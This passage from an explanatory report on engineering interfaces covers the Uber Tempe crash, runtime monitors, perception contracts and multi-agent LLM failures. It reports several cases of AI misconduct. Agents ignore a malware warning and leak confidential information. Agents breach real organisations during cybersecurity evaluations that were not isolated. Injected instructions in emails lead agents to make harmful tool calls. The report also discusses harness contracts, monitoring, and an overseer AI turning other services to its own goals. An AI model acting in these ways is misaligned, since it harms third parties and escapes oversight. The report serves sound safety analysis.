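A value above about 3.8 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the data have almost certainly changed. But someone has to choose to record brightness, and the test needs many pictures, so it can't detect a single strange picture.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It does not explain how the car's classifier worked internally, but such programs normally learn from labelled examples.

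The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
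| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The path-prediction software discarded the object's earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it relied on the labels being stable as well as correct. Even a stable label might not have been enough, because the software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

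The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely without exceeding its braking limits. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left.

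That second mattered. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and by its recorded speeds it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police estimated that its brakes could slow it by about 9 metres per second every second, which gives a stopping distance of

19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than the actual 39 mph.

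The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two companies gave reasonable grounds: both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no rule for which system to obey if both sent commands. But Uber did not fully replace the protection it had removed. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

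That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also called such distraction a typical effect of monitoring automation and criticised Uber for doing too little about it. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the video of them. Like Boeing with MCAS, Uber relied on people to respond promptly without good evidence that they would.

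Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about an accident it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle pedestrians in other unusual situations.

### Design domains

An operational design domain lists the conditions in which engineers intend an automated system to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers can check many of these conditions without defining what a normal image looks like.

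Uber set such limits for its cars, allowing them to drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. The Tempe crash happened within all of these limits. They didn't account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and Uber trained operators to watch for them. Ariane's specification had a similar gap because it left out the rocket's trajectory.

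A design domain also has to match the training data. Dario and colleagues defined one for software that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing, with ranges for the aircraft's distance, angle of approach and tilt. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 pictures (64%) in the public training set fell within these ranges. The domain also required clear daylight, but the researchers could not check this because the data set did not record the weather.

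### Monitors

A monitor checks inputs or results while the system is running and rejects those it considers unsafe. Dario and colleagues tried three on 2,212 simulated landing pictures. One compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the design domain. Another, an out-of-distribution monitor, rejected pictures whose brightness, colour saturation or level of detail was unusual compared with the training set. A model-scope monitor looked inside the network for values unlike those that accompany correct detections. The last column below follows from their results:

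| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all pictures) | Correct results rejected (% of all pictures) | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all pictures, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The comparison is a little unfair to the design-domain monitor, which is supposed to reject pictures outside the domain even if the network gets them right. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate the method.

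More sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors also make many errors. Researchers often set a detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that a standard method accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar inputs across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar pictures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. Such a detector would flag about 34 of them and 495 familiar ones, so about 94% of its alarms would be false.

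Results depend heavily on the test. One model in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) wrongly accepted an average of 21.2% of unfamiliar pictures in other data sets but 65.0% in a new, harder one. On the new set, all 21 detectors wrongly accepted at least 64.4% with every model. Cleaning up 11 data sets lowered the average error from 22.6% to 12.2%, so flawed tests explain part of the poor results. But *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduced a set of 3.1 million images for testing detection, concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved.

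Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss any errors the network made on familiar pictures, and it would flag unfamiliar pictures that the network got right. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a paper on agents built on language models, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) add that such a detector does not establish whether the system is inside its design domain.

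Monitors seem more promising when engineers can define the danger. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes one that warns a test pilot when the aircraft's predicted state resembles those in 50 simulated flights that became unsafe. The user sets a limit on the share of failures the monitor may miss, and in simulation the share it missed stayed below that limit. The monitor is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if future failures resemble the simulated ones. With 50 examples, the user cannot usefully set the limit below about 1 in 51.

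### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how accurate the information from images must be, without describing the images themselves. For each true state *x* of a vehicle, it gives a set *M*(*x*) of estimates that the perception software may return. Miao and colleagues require conformance, meaning that the software's real estimates lie in *M*(*x*) in every permitted environment, and correctness, meaning that the vehicle stays within a chosen set of safe states whichever estimate in *M*(*x*) the controller acts on.

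Suppose a vehicle is safe within 0.5 metres of a centre line, and its controller moves it back by half the estimated distance. If the estimate can be wrong by up to *e* metres, the vehicle's next position is at most

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*e* = 0.25 + 0.5*e*

metres from the line. This stays within 0.5 metres as long as *e* is no more than 0.5. The controller's designers therefore need only one number from the perception team. They can prove correctness with ordinary mathematics, but the perception team can only test conformance on sample pictures, and the samples may leave out the conditions that matter.

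Miao and colleagues also used the idea while a simulated car was driving. Their software worked backwards from each estimate to the true states that could have produced it, then acted on the riskiest one. It prevented 33 of 45 cruise control failures in various kinds of weather and made journeys only 2.8% longer. They attributed the other 12 failures to contracts that did not fully match the real perception software.

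Several studies have used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line of a taxiway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) started from the safety requirements, allowed for arbitrarily wrong estimates, and derived what the rest of the system needs from the network. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) points out that assumptions derived this way do not account for how the actual perception software behaves, so the network may be unable to meet them.

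*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead modelled the complete loop of camera, network and controller as a chain of probabilities. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, refined this by separating bright pictures from dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the angle correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably started on the line and pointing straight ahead, they calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far in 40 steps:

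- 3.0% in bright light
- 55.1% in the dark
- 30.7% with the bright and dark pictures pooled

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for bright light and much too low for the dark.

Watson and colleagues can also extend such results to longer journeys. If the risk in each period is at most *ε*, and each period ends in a condition that the next one may start from, the risk over *k* periods is at most

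1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

A component with a 1% risk of failure per period has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 50 periods, so one that seems accurate in a short test may not be safe enough for long use.

All these calculations apply only to the conditions in which the pictures were collected. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that no existing perception contract gave a guarantee after those conditions changed. They proposed collecting data in the new environment and calculating the probability that the old model still covers it. They have tested this only on an artificial route-following task and a simple simulated car.

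### Aviation guidance

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Dario and colleagues report that the paper applies the idea of a design domain to individual learned components. The agency also recommends training data that represent the domain and stresses the need to detect unfamiliar inputs. In 2019 the standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE began work on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation.

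Guidance like EASA's is most useful where engineers know which condition matters and can measure it. A design domain for TaxiNet could exclude darkness, and a cheap light sensor could enforce the limit. Comparing the training pictures with the domain would also have shown that more than a third of the runway pictures were outside it. The requirement to detect unfamiliar inputs is much harder to meet. Dario and colleagues concluded that their monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

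## How compositions of AI services fail and what interface rules achieve

TaxiNet, the taxiway neural network, sends its controller two numbers, so engineers can state how wrong those numbers may be. This is much harder to do for many newer AI services, which run on large language models and send each other requests and reports in ordinary language.

A developer turns such a model into an agent by adding a harness, the ordinary software that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and controls which of them take effect. Researchers have recorded thousands of runs in which several agents share a task, and have tested rules that a harness can enforce. The rules work well when someone can state them exactly, but exact rules cover only part of what agents rely on each other for.

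### What the agent protocols specify

Two open standards describe how agents connect to tools and to each other. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to link agents to tools and data. An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the fields it accepts. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. A2A links agents that may have different owners. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Other agents can send it tasks and check whether each task is in progress, needs more information, has finished or has failed.

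Compared with the layers of an interface from the first section, the two protocols cover the upper rows of this table much better than the lower ones:

| Layer | What the protocols provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | The structure of messages and the fields of a tool | The structure of anything written as free text |
| Meaning and units | A description in ordinary language | Whether both sides understand it the same way |
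| Permitted range | A way to set limits on a tool's inputs | Which tasks an agent does well, and how often it is wrong |
| Timing | Progress reports and the state of a task | How old a fact may be when an agent acts on it |
| Behaviour after a fault | Error messages and a "failed" state | What happens when an answer is wrong but looks normal |
| Ownership | Ways to identify and authorise the other side | Who has to agree before a tool or the model behind an agent changes |

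An MCP server can announce that its tools have changed, but it doesn't need anyone's consent to change them, whereas both sides must agree to changes under an interface control document. A tool can also carry a label such as "read-only". Under the specification, clients should not rely on these labels unless they trust the server, because the protocol cannot check whether they are true.

### Failures in recorded runs

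The best-known study of failing agent teams is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It covers records of more than 1,600 runs from seven systems and describes 14 ways to fail, in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, and the agents in each team worked towards a common goal.

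Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that act for different people or companies, such as a buyer and a seller. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had an isolated computing environment with private documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only through messages. The researchers compared the agents' claims with logs of what had happened, and described 20 kinds of failure.

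The two teams sorted different tasks by different rules, and Shekkizhar and colleagues report which failures occur but not how common they are. The higher number therefore does not mean that newer agents fail in more ways.

Many of the failures began when nobody asked for missing information. Agents that could look up every other agent in a directory often contacted none of them unless the task said that another agent held a particular document. In one legal task, an agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and would have received a request for it. Similarly, the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter did not know for much of the flight that the spacecraft was sending its own velocity figures.

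Limits such as a price ceiling or a required approval also sometimes disappeared when one agent delegated part of a task to another. Lead agents submitted their results before the other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

In all these runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about documents and systems on trust. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading only another agent's quotations from those outlets.

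That finding relies partly on automated tagging to search the traces, which may have missed some checks. In some scenarios, only one agent had access to the web or to a document, so the others could not have checked the source. They could still have asked for better evidence or marked the claim as unverified.

Checks did happen when the system ran them automatically, for example by comparing two sets of numbers and reporting a mismatch. Warnings sent as messages were less effective. In one software task, a security agent marked a package as malicious and told the others to block it, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. That agent had received the warning, but nothing in the system required it to stop the release.

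A good overall score can hide an agent's misconduct. In one negotiation over a service failure, both sides recorded the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure, so the researchers scored its conduct 4 out of 10.

When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the A2A connection with a direct relay of messages, the results did not change systematically. They propose adding fields to the protocol for what an agent can do, where a claim comes from and who may see it. The harness could then check these fields, although an agent could still fill them in wrongly.

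### Facts that nobody on the team can see

More careful agents could have avoided many of these failures, but in other cases care would not help because the team lacks the fact that determines the right action. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition for when this happens. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, Tote AI, and Heng has promised the code and run records but not yet released them.

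Suppose an agent has to edit a price list, and the server accepts an edit only if the agent names the current version. The agent can see in the log that a colleague created version 2 and then did something else, but it cannot read what. The colleague may have confirmed version 2, which would make it current, or cancelled it, which would leave version 1 current. The log looks the same to the agent in both cases, so the agent gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

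Let *C*(*x*) be the set of valid actions in world *x*, and let *y* be what the agent observes. Heng calls the result the observation-aliasing theorem: a rule for choosing actions can be right in every world if and only if, for every observation *y*,

⋂ *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅

where the intersection covers all the worlds that produce *y*. The proof is short. A rule that is always right picks an action that is valid in all of those worlds, so the intersection contains at least that action. Conversely, if no intersection is empty, the rule can pick an action from each. In the example, the valid sets are {version 2} and {version 1}, which have nothing in common. If "wait" counted as a valid action in both worlds, a safe rule would exist, though the agent would never edit the list.

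Guessing does not solve the problem either. If *k* indistinguishable worlds each require a different action, the probabilities of success in those worlds add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the probability is no more than 1/*k*. Agents cannot improve on this by talking only to each other, because their messages add nothing to what they collectively knew already.

Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which the last event in a log had three possible forms. The model, GPT-6 Sol, solved all 40 when the event was visible and between 12 and 17 when it was hidden, about what guessing would give. Longer reasoning, a second agent as verifier and a vote among five answers made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40.

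A companion study repeated the test on 80 new tasks with two Claude models. Without the deciding fact, Opus 5.5 solved 13 to 21 tasks and Haiku 5.5 solved at most 6, both fewer than the about 27 expected from guessing. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing.

The theorem almost follows from its definitions, and Heng built the tasks to meet its condition, so these results don't show how often real agents lack a deciding fact. The theorem is more useful for working out why a team fails. Before adding another reviewing agent, a developer can ask whether it would see anything new, since one more reviewer with the same documents would not have helped Ariane 5.

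### Errors that appear only around a loop

Agents can also have all the facts they need and still end up with records that do not fit together. In an example from Heng, three agents record the length of the same beam in different units:

1. The design agent has 1 metre and converts it to 1,000 millimetres.
2. The fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches by dividing by 25, although the correct figure is 25.4. It gets 40 inches.
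3. The cost agent correctly multiplies by 0.0254 to get back to metres, and finds 1.016 metres.

A check that converts a value to inches and back would pass, because dividing by 25 and then multiplying by 25 returns the original number. Following the length around the whole loop would expose the error, as would a reviewer who knew the correct factor or the automated unit checking described earlier. The loop check is most useful when no standard conversion exists, for example when two companies sort their customers into different categories.

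A system with many connections contains a huge number of loops, but they are not all independent. If *V* agents are all linked, directly or through others, by *E* reversible conversions, the number of checks needed is

*E* − *V* + 1

For the three agents this is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Ten agents that all exchange data with each other have 45 links and need 36 loop checks. If nine of them exchange data only with the tenth, there are nine links and no loops, so checking each link is enough. The tenth agent then has to hold all the shared data correctly.

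Heng also looked for such errors in public data, using programs that match terms between vocabularies, such as "author" in one and "writer" in another. In 23 of 45 sets of matches from 2018 to 2024, a chain of plausible matches linked two distinct terms in the same vocabulary. Comparing only two vocabularies at a time could not have revealed these errors.

When each agent in an experiment saw only one pair of vocabularies, 9 of 40 combined results contained such a collision. An agent that saw everything left none. A check of the whole network found all nine collisions, but the agents removed 47 matches to resolve them, and the average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

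### Shared limits and stale information

A team of agents can exceed a shared limit even when each agent respects it. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each sees that nobody has spent anything, each can reasonably spend 6, for a total of 12.

Heng gave a team of three agents a task with a limit of 20 commands in total, and ran it five times under each of several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands issued |
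|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Agents could see the current count | 4 of 5 | 29 (median) |
| Harness rejected every command after the 20th | 0 of 5 | 20 |
| One agent had a quota of 14, another a quota of 6 | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

Five runs with one model are a small sample, but the absence of violations under enforcement was not luck, because the harness made a 21st command impossible. Surprisingly, showing the agents the count had little effect. Enforcement did not reduce the team's average progress on the task. However, software can enforce a limit only on what it measures. In an earlier trial, enforcement made no difference because the harness counted something other than the commands the limit covered.

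Information can also go out of date between the time an agent reads it and the time it acts. Heng tested this in a simulated telecom service by changing customers' records during that interval. A harness that checked only the company's current rules let the agent act on the outdated information in all ten runs. Another harness recorded which version of each fact the agent had read, compared it with the current version before allowing the action, and stopped the action in all ten. Databases have long used this method, but it is hard to know everything that influenced a language model's decision.

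In two other telecom tasks, the agents did reread the changed fact without prompting. This shows that agents sometimes check facts on their own, although here they were checking a record rather than another agent's claim.

### Contracts around a call to a model

A harness can enforce a contract only if its programmers write one. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent programs where ordinary code calls a model and acts on the reply. Almost half of the models' outputs determined what the program did next or ran as code, and in 73% of those cases no person saw the output.

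The researchers wanted to find missing checks, which leave no trace in a program. They had one AI agent describe the purpose of each call and a second derive the necessary conditions from that description, without seeing the code. A third agent listed the conditions the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked all or a sample of the results at each step.

The programs had plenty of checks, but few complete contracts:

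- 82% of the calls had checks in the code both before and after the call.
- 63% of the expected conditions had a gap, most often because the check covered only some cases.
- 5.3% of the calls met all of their expected conditions. The median call met a third.

Programmers mostly checked the form of a reply. For example, code might confirm that the model had named a tool in the right format, but not that the tool was one it had been offered. Programs never verified 67% of the conditions written into the request, leaving them only as instructions to the model. Some programs also treated an empty or unreadable reply from a safety check as permission to proceed.

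The 5.3% figure overstates the danger. Other analysts might have expected different conditions, and most of the 1,697 gaps could do little harm because a later check caught the problem or nothing important used the value. Weng and colleagues identified 114 gaps where the missing condition could have prevented or limited harm. They traced these to 60 underlying faults and were able to trigger 38 of them. Code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases but completely blocked only 23 of the faults. Some of the others needed a judgement about meaning that simple code cannot make.

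### Contracts checked while an agent works

Some rules concern the order of an agent's actions, so no single call contains enough information to check them. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply assume-guarantee contracts to the whole sequence of tool calls. In one of their examples, an agent may give a refund only after approval, and only up to $42. In temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with words like "always" and "until", the guarantee is

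(¬refund **U** approval) ∧ **G**(refund → amount ≤ 42)

**U** means "until" and **G** means "always". The first part forbids refunds until an approval has occurred, and the second limits every refund. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, the software blocks the call before it takes effect and sends the agent the reason. The software can also report whether the agent broke the contract or its environment did, for example by supplying incorrect authorisation data.

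The researchers tested this on simulated customer service in seven fields, including banking and healthcare:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

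The contracts added roughly 7% to the time a task took, which was about 2 seconds without rules. They also depended less on the quality of the model than written instructions did. With a weaker model, the contracts still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while written instructions blocked only 45%.

These are good results for a favourable case. The benchmark comes with explicit procedures, and the researchers built the contracts from them, so the test shows what enforcement achieves once someone has written down the right rules. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and the software they tested is based on the company's own.

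A harder test used recorded runs in which outsiders hid instructions in emails and other material that the agents read. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call, for example because they only distracted the agent. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves, and partitioning on an aircraft is also weak against this kind of failure.

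Each of these contracts covers one agent and treats the others as part of its environment. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards combining contracts, and Bensalem and colleagues list the extension to several agents as an open problem. To combine contracts, engineers have to write each guarantee exactly. That is easy for a refund limit, but nobody has a way to write "this summary leaves out nothing important" as exactly.

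### Evaluations that were not isolated

The assumption in a contract can also be false. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI described the incident in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

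Such a test is acceptable only if the model cannot reach anyone outside it. When a laboratory hires a contractor to run the test, each company may believe that the other has closed the internet connection. A model told that every target belongs to the exercise may have no way to tell a real company from a simulated one, as in the example of the two price lists. More careful instructions would not reliably prevent this. Someone has to be responsible for the assumption of isolation and test it from inside the environment before the model starts, much as an end-to-end test would have checked the orbiter's thruster file.

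### The reliability of ten services

Even when every assumption is true, a long chain of good services can be mediocre. Suppose a task needs ten services, and each gives a correct result 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

Dropping the strong assumption of independence cannot make the result much worse. The probability that at least one service fails is at most the sum of the ten individual probabilities, or 10%, so the whole chain works at least 90% of the time. It works exactly 90% of the time if no two services ever fail on the same task. If they always fail together, it works 99% of the time, so shared failures make the chain more reliable when every service has to succeed.

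The minimum becomes useless in larger systems. For a hundred services at 99%, independence gives about 37%, and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

These figures also require each service to be right 99% of the time on the inputs it actually gets from the others. A supplier that tested its service only on prepared inputs has not shown this. If each service works 99% of the time when all the earlier ones have succeeded, the 90.4% is exact even without independence, by the chain rule of probability. Bensalem and colleagues use the same rule to combine three successive checks on a single agent's plan, surroundings and movements.

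Shared failures do harm when one service is there to catch another's mistakes, because both may then fail on the same tasks.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this overlap in an experiment with 18,000 tasks, in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same small model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. If two agents that each fail 1% of the time had the same overlap, both would fail on

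2 × 0.9 / (1 + 0.9) × 1% ≈ 0.95%

of tasks, about 95 times the 0.01% expected under independence. This only illustrates the size of the effect, because the agents in the experiment failed much more often than 1% of the time.

Some of the overlap may have come from difficult tasks or from the second agent's dependence on the first one's work. But using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, so the shared model was part of the cause. Choosing that model from a different company made no further significant difference. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor safeguard, for much the same reason that Ariane 5's backup guidance unit was.

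Engineers can improve on the guaranteed minimum by measuring how often services succeed together. In data from a four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee a reliability of 24.6% from the results for single services and pairs. Adding the results for groups of three raised the guaranteed minimum to 41.2%. They warn against substituting an assumed statistical pattern for the missing measurements, because if the pattern is wrong, more data will make engineers more confident in the wrong answer.

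The most direct method is to run the complete system and count the failures. To show with 95% confidence that it works at least 99% of the time, engineers need 299 independent runs without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. The result applies only to the kinds of tasks, models and connections tested, so engineers have to repeat the test if a supplier replaces the model behind its service.

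## Do interface failures favour a unified AI agent or better decomposition?

A developer could remove most of the hand-offs between ten services by giving the whole task to a unified agent, a single AI system that does a broad range of work itself. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether AI development will go that way and whether it should. The debate mixes the performance of each design with its safety, and most of the experiments test only performance.

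### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) responded to Drexler's proposal by arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. For example, a service that only finds dates in contracts is easy to limit, but a company would need hundreds like it to replace a lawyer. A service that handles a whole legal dispute can work with few others, but it needs the broad knowledge and planning ability that make people worry about unified agents.

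Ngo gave several reasons why weak services would lose. Many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his post, he kept revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. He also thought people specify interfaces badly because they don't understand how the best internal structures work. Developers already got better results on fairly simple tasks from end-to-end training, which trains a whole system at once and lets it learn its own internal connections. Finally, many services would need the same abilities, so building them once would be more efficient.

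All these reasons concern competitiveness. Ngo accepted that a powerful AI could consist of modules, and objected only to requiring that people specify or understand them. He thought a superintelligent system of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a superintelligent unified agent. His argument is therefore mainly a prediction about what developers will build, and it gives them no safety reason to build a unified agent.

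He also doubted that a system of services would stay divided. Some service has to choose and combine the others for each new task, and this "overseer" would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. If the overseer pursued a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve that goal. Companies would also be tempted to remove people who slow the system down, such as a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice.

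### Drexler's case for boundaries

Drexler sees an interface's limits on information as a means of control. A service cannot use or pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. A scheduling service with no access to medical records, for example, can reveal only what it can infer about them from other data. Developers can also erase a service's memory after each task and monitor which other services it calls. A system that plans food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to one that helps synthesise neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

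Boundaries also let developers compare several proposals, send them to independent reviewers and have other systems attack them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler proposes running large projects this way. Competing models would propose plans, and people would choose among them with help from AI advisers that look for problems. Specialised agents would carry out the steps, while other systems would monitor the budget and progress and report to people.

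Drexler's answer to the problem of indivisible tasks is that engineers usually build a broad system by joining components they already have, so they never need to cut up a finished whole. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he adds an argument about cost. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more data. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could therefore train

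(500 / 50)² = 100

models with 50 billion each. This counts only computation. As Drexler says, specialised models also need experts who can choose the training data and judge the results, and someone has to coordinate the models.

By 2025, Drexler expected large general models to do that coordination, keeping the whole task in view and directing the specialists. This is a fairly good answer to Ngo's example of the essay, but it also creates the overseer that Ngo warned about. Drexler acknowledges that such a model could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own, and that new combinations of understandable modules can create new risks. He had already written in 2019 that linked services might unintentionally start to behave like an agent. He thought developers could learn to avoid such combinations more easily than they could confine a self-modifying agent, but avoiding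 them requires someone with authority over the whole combination.

A single language model can now translate, write programs and make plans, and Drexler says he did not foresee how general such models would become. He had expected pressure to save computation to strip services of abilities they did not need, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. A developer can still withhold a password or a customer's records from a service built on one of these models, but can no longer assume that it lacks knowledge of subjects such as chemistry.

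### Interfaces that remain in a unified agent

A unified agent has fewer interfaces, but it still relies on tools, people and the physical world. MCAS was built on false assumptions about a sensor and the pilots, and merging the aircraft's software into one program would not have corrected them.

A unified agent also relies on its own earlier work. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness has to cut or summarise the record of earlier steps. If the agent reads a contract on Monday and works from a summary of it on Friday, it can miss a clause just as it could with another agent's summary. Using one agent reduces this loss of information but does not eliminate it.

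The hand-offs inside a model are also harder to inspect. When one service sends another a payment request, the harness can record it and block it if the amount exceeds a limit. Inside a neural network, the same information is spread over many numbers with no agreed format. Drexler suggests training a second network to test whether a particular kind of information is present, but he excludes cases where the first system is actively hiding it.

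Separate services could lose this advantage. Drexler expects them to exchange lists of numbers taken from inside the models, because these can carry more meaning than text. That would partly answer Ngo's complaint about badly designed interfaces, but the messages would be about as hard for people to read as the inside of a unified agent. Developers may therefore have to choose between a connection that loses little information and one they can check.

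### Experiments with one agent and with teams

Researchers at Google and MIT tested when a team of agents does better than one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which much stronger models have since overtaken. They gave six sets of tasks to a single agent and to four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
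- **Centralised:** an orchestrating agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrating agent directs the work, but the others can also message each other.

The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams, some of them calculated from the percentage changes that the researchers report:

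| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all tasks and teams, using a team reduced performance by an average of 0.3%, so whether to use one depends almost entirely on the task.

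Examples from the runs suggest why. To assess a merger, one agent could study the news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to investigate these one after another and made little progress on any of them. In Minecraft, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and finished. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. These results support Ngo's premise that some tasks don't divide well, but financial analysis shows that others do.

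Kim and colleagues matched the total number of steps, but they report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent. The teams' losses are more striking because this extra computation did not prevent them, but it may have contributed to the teams' gains.

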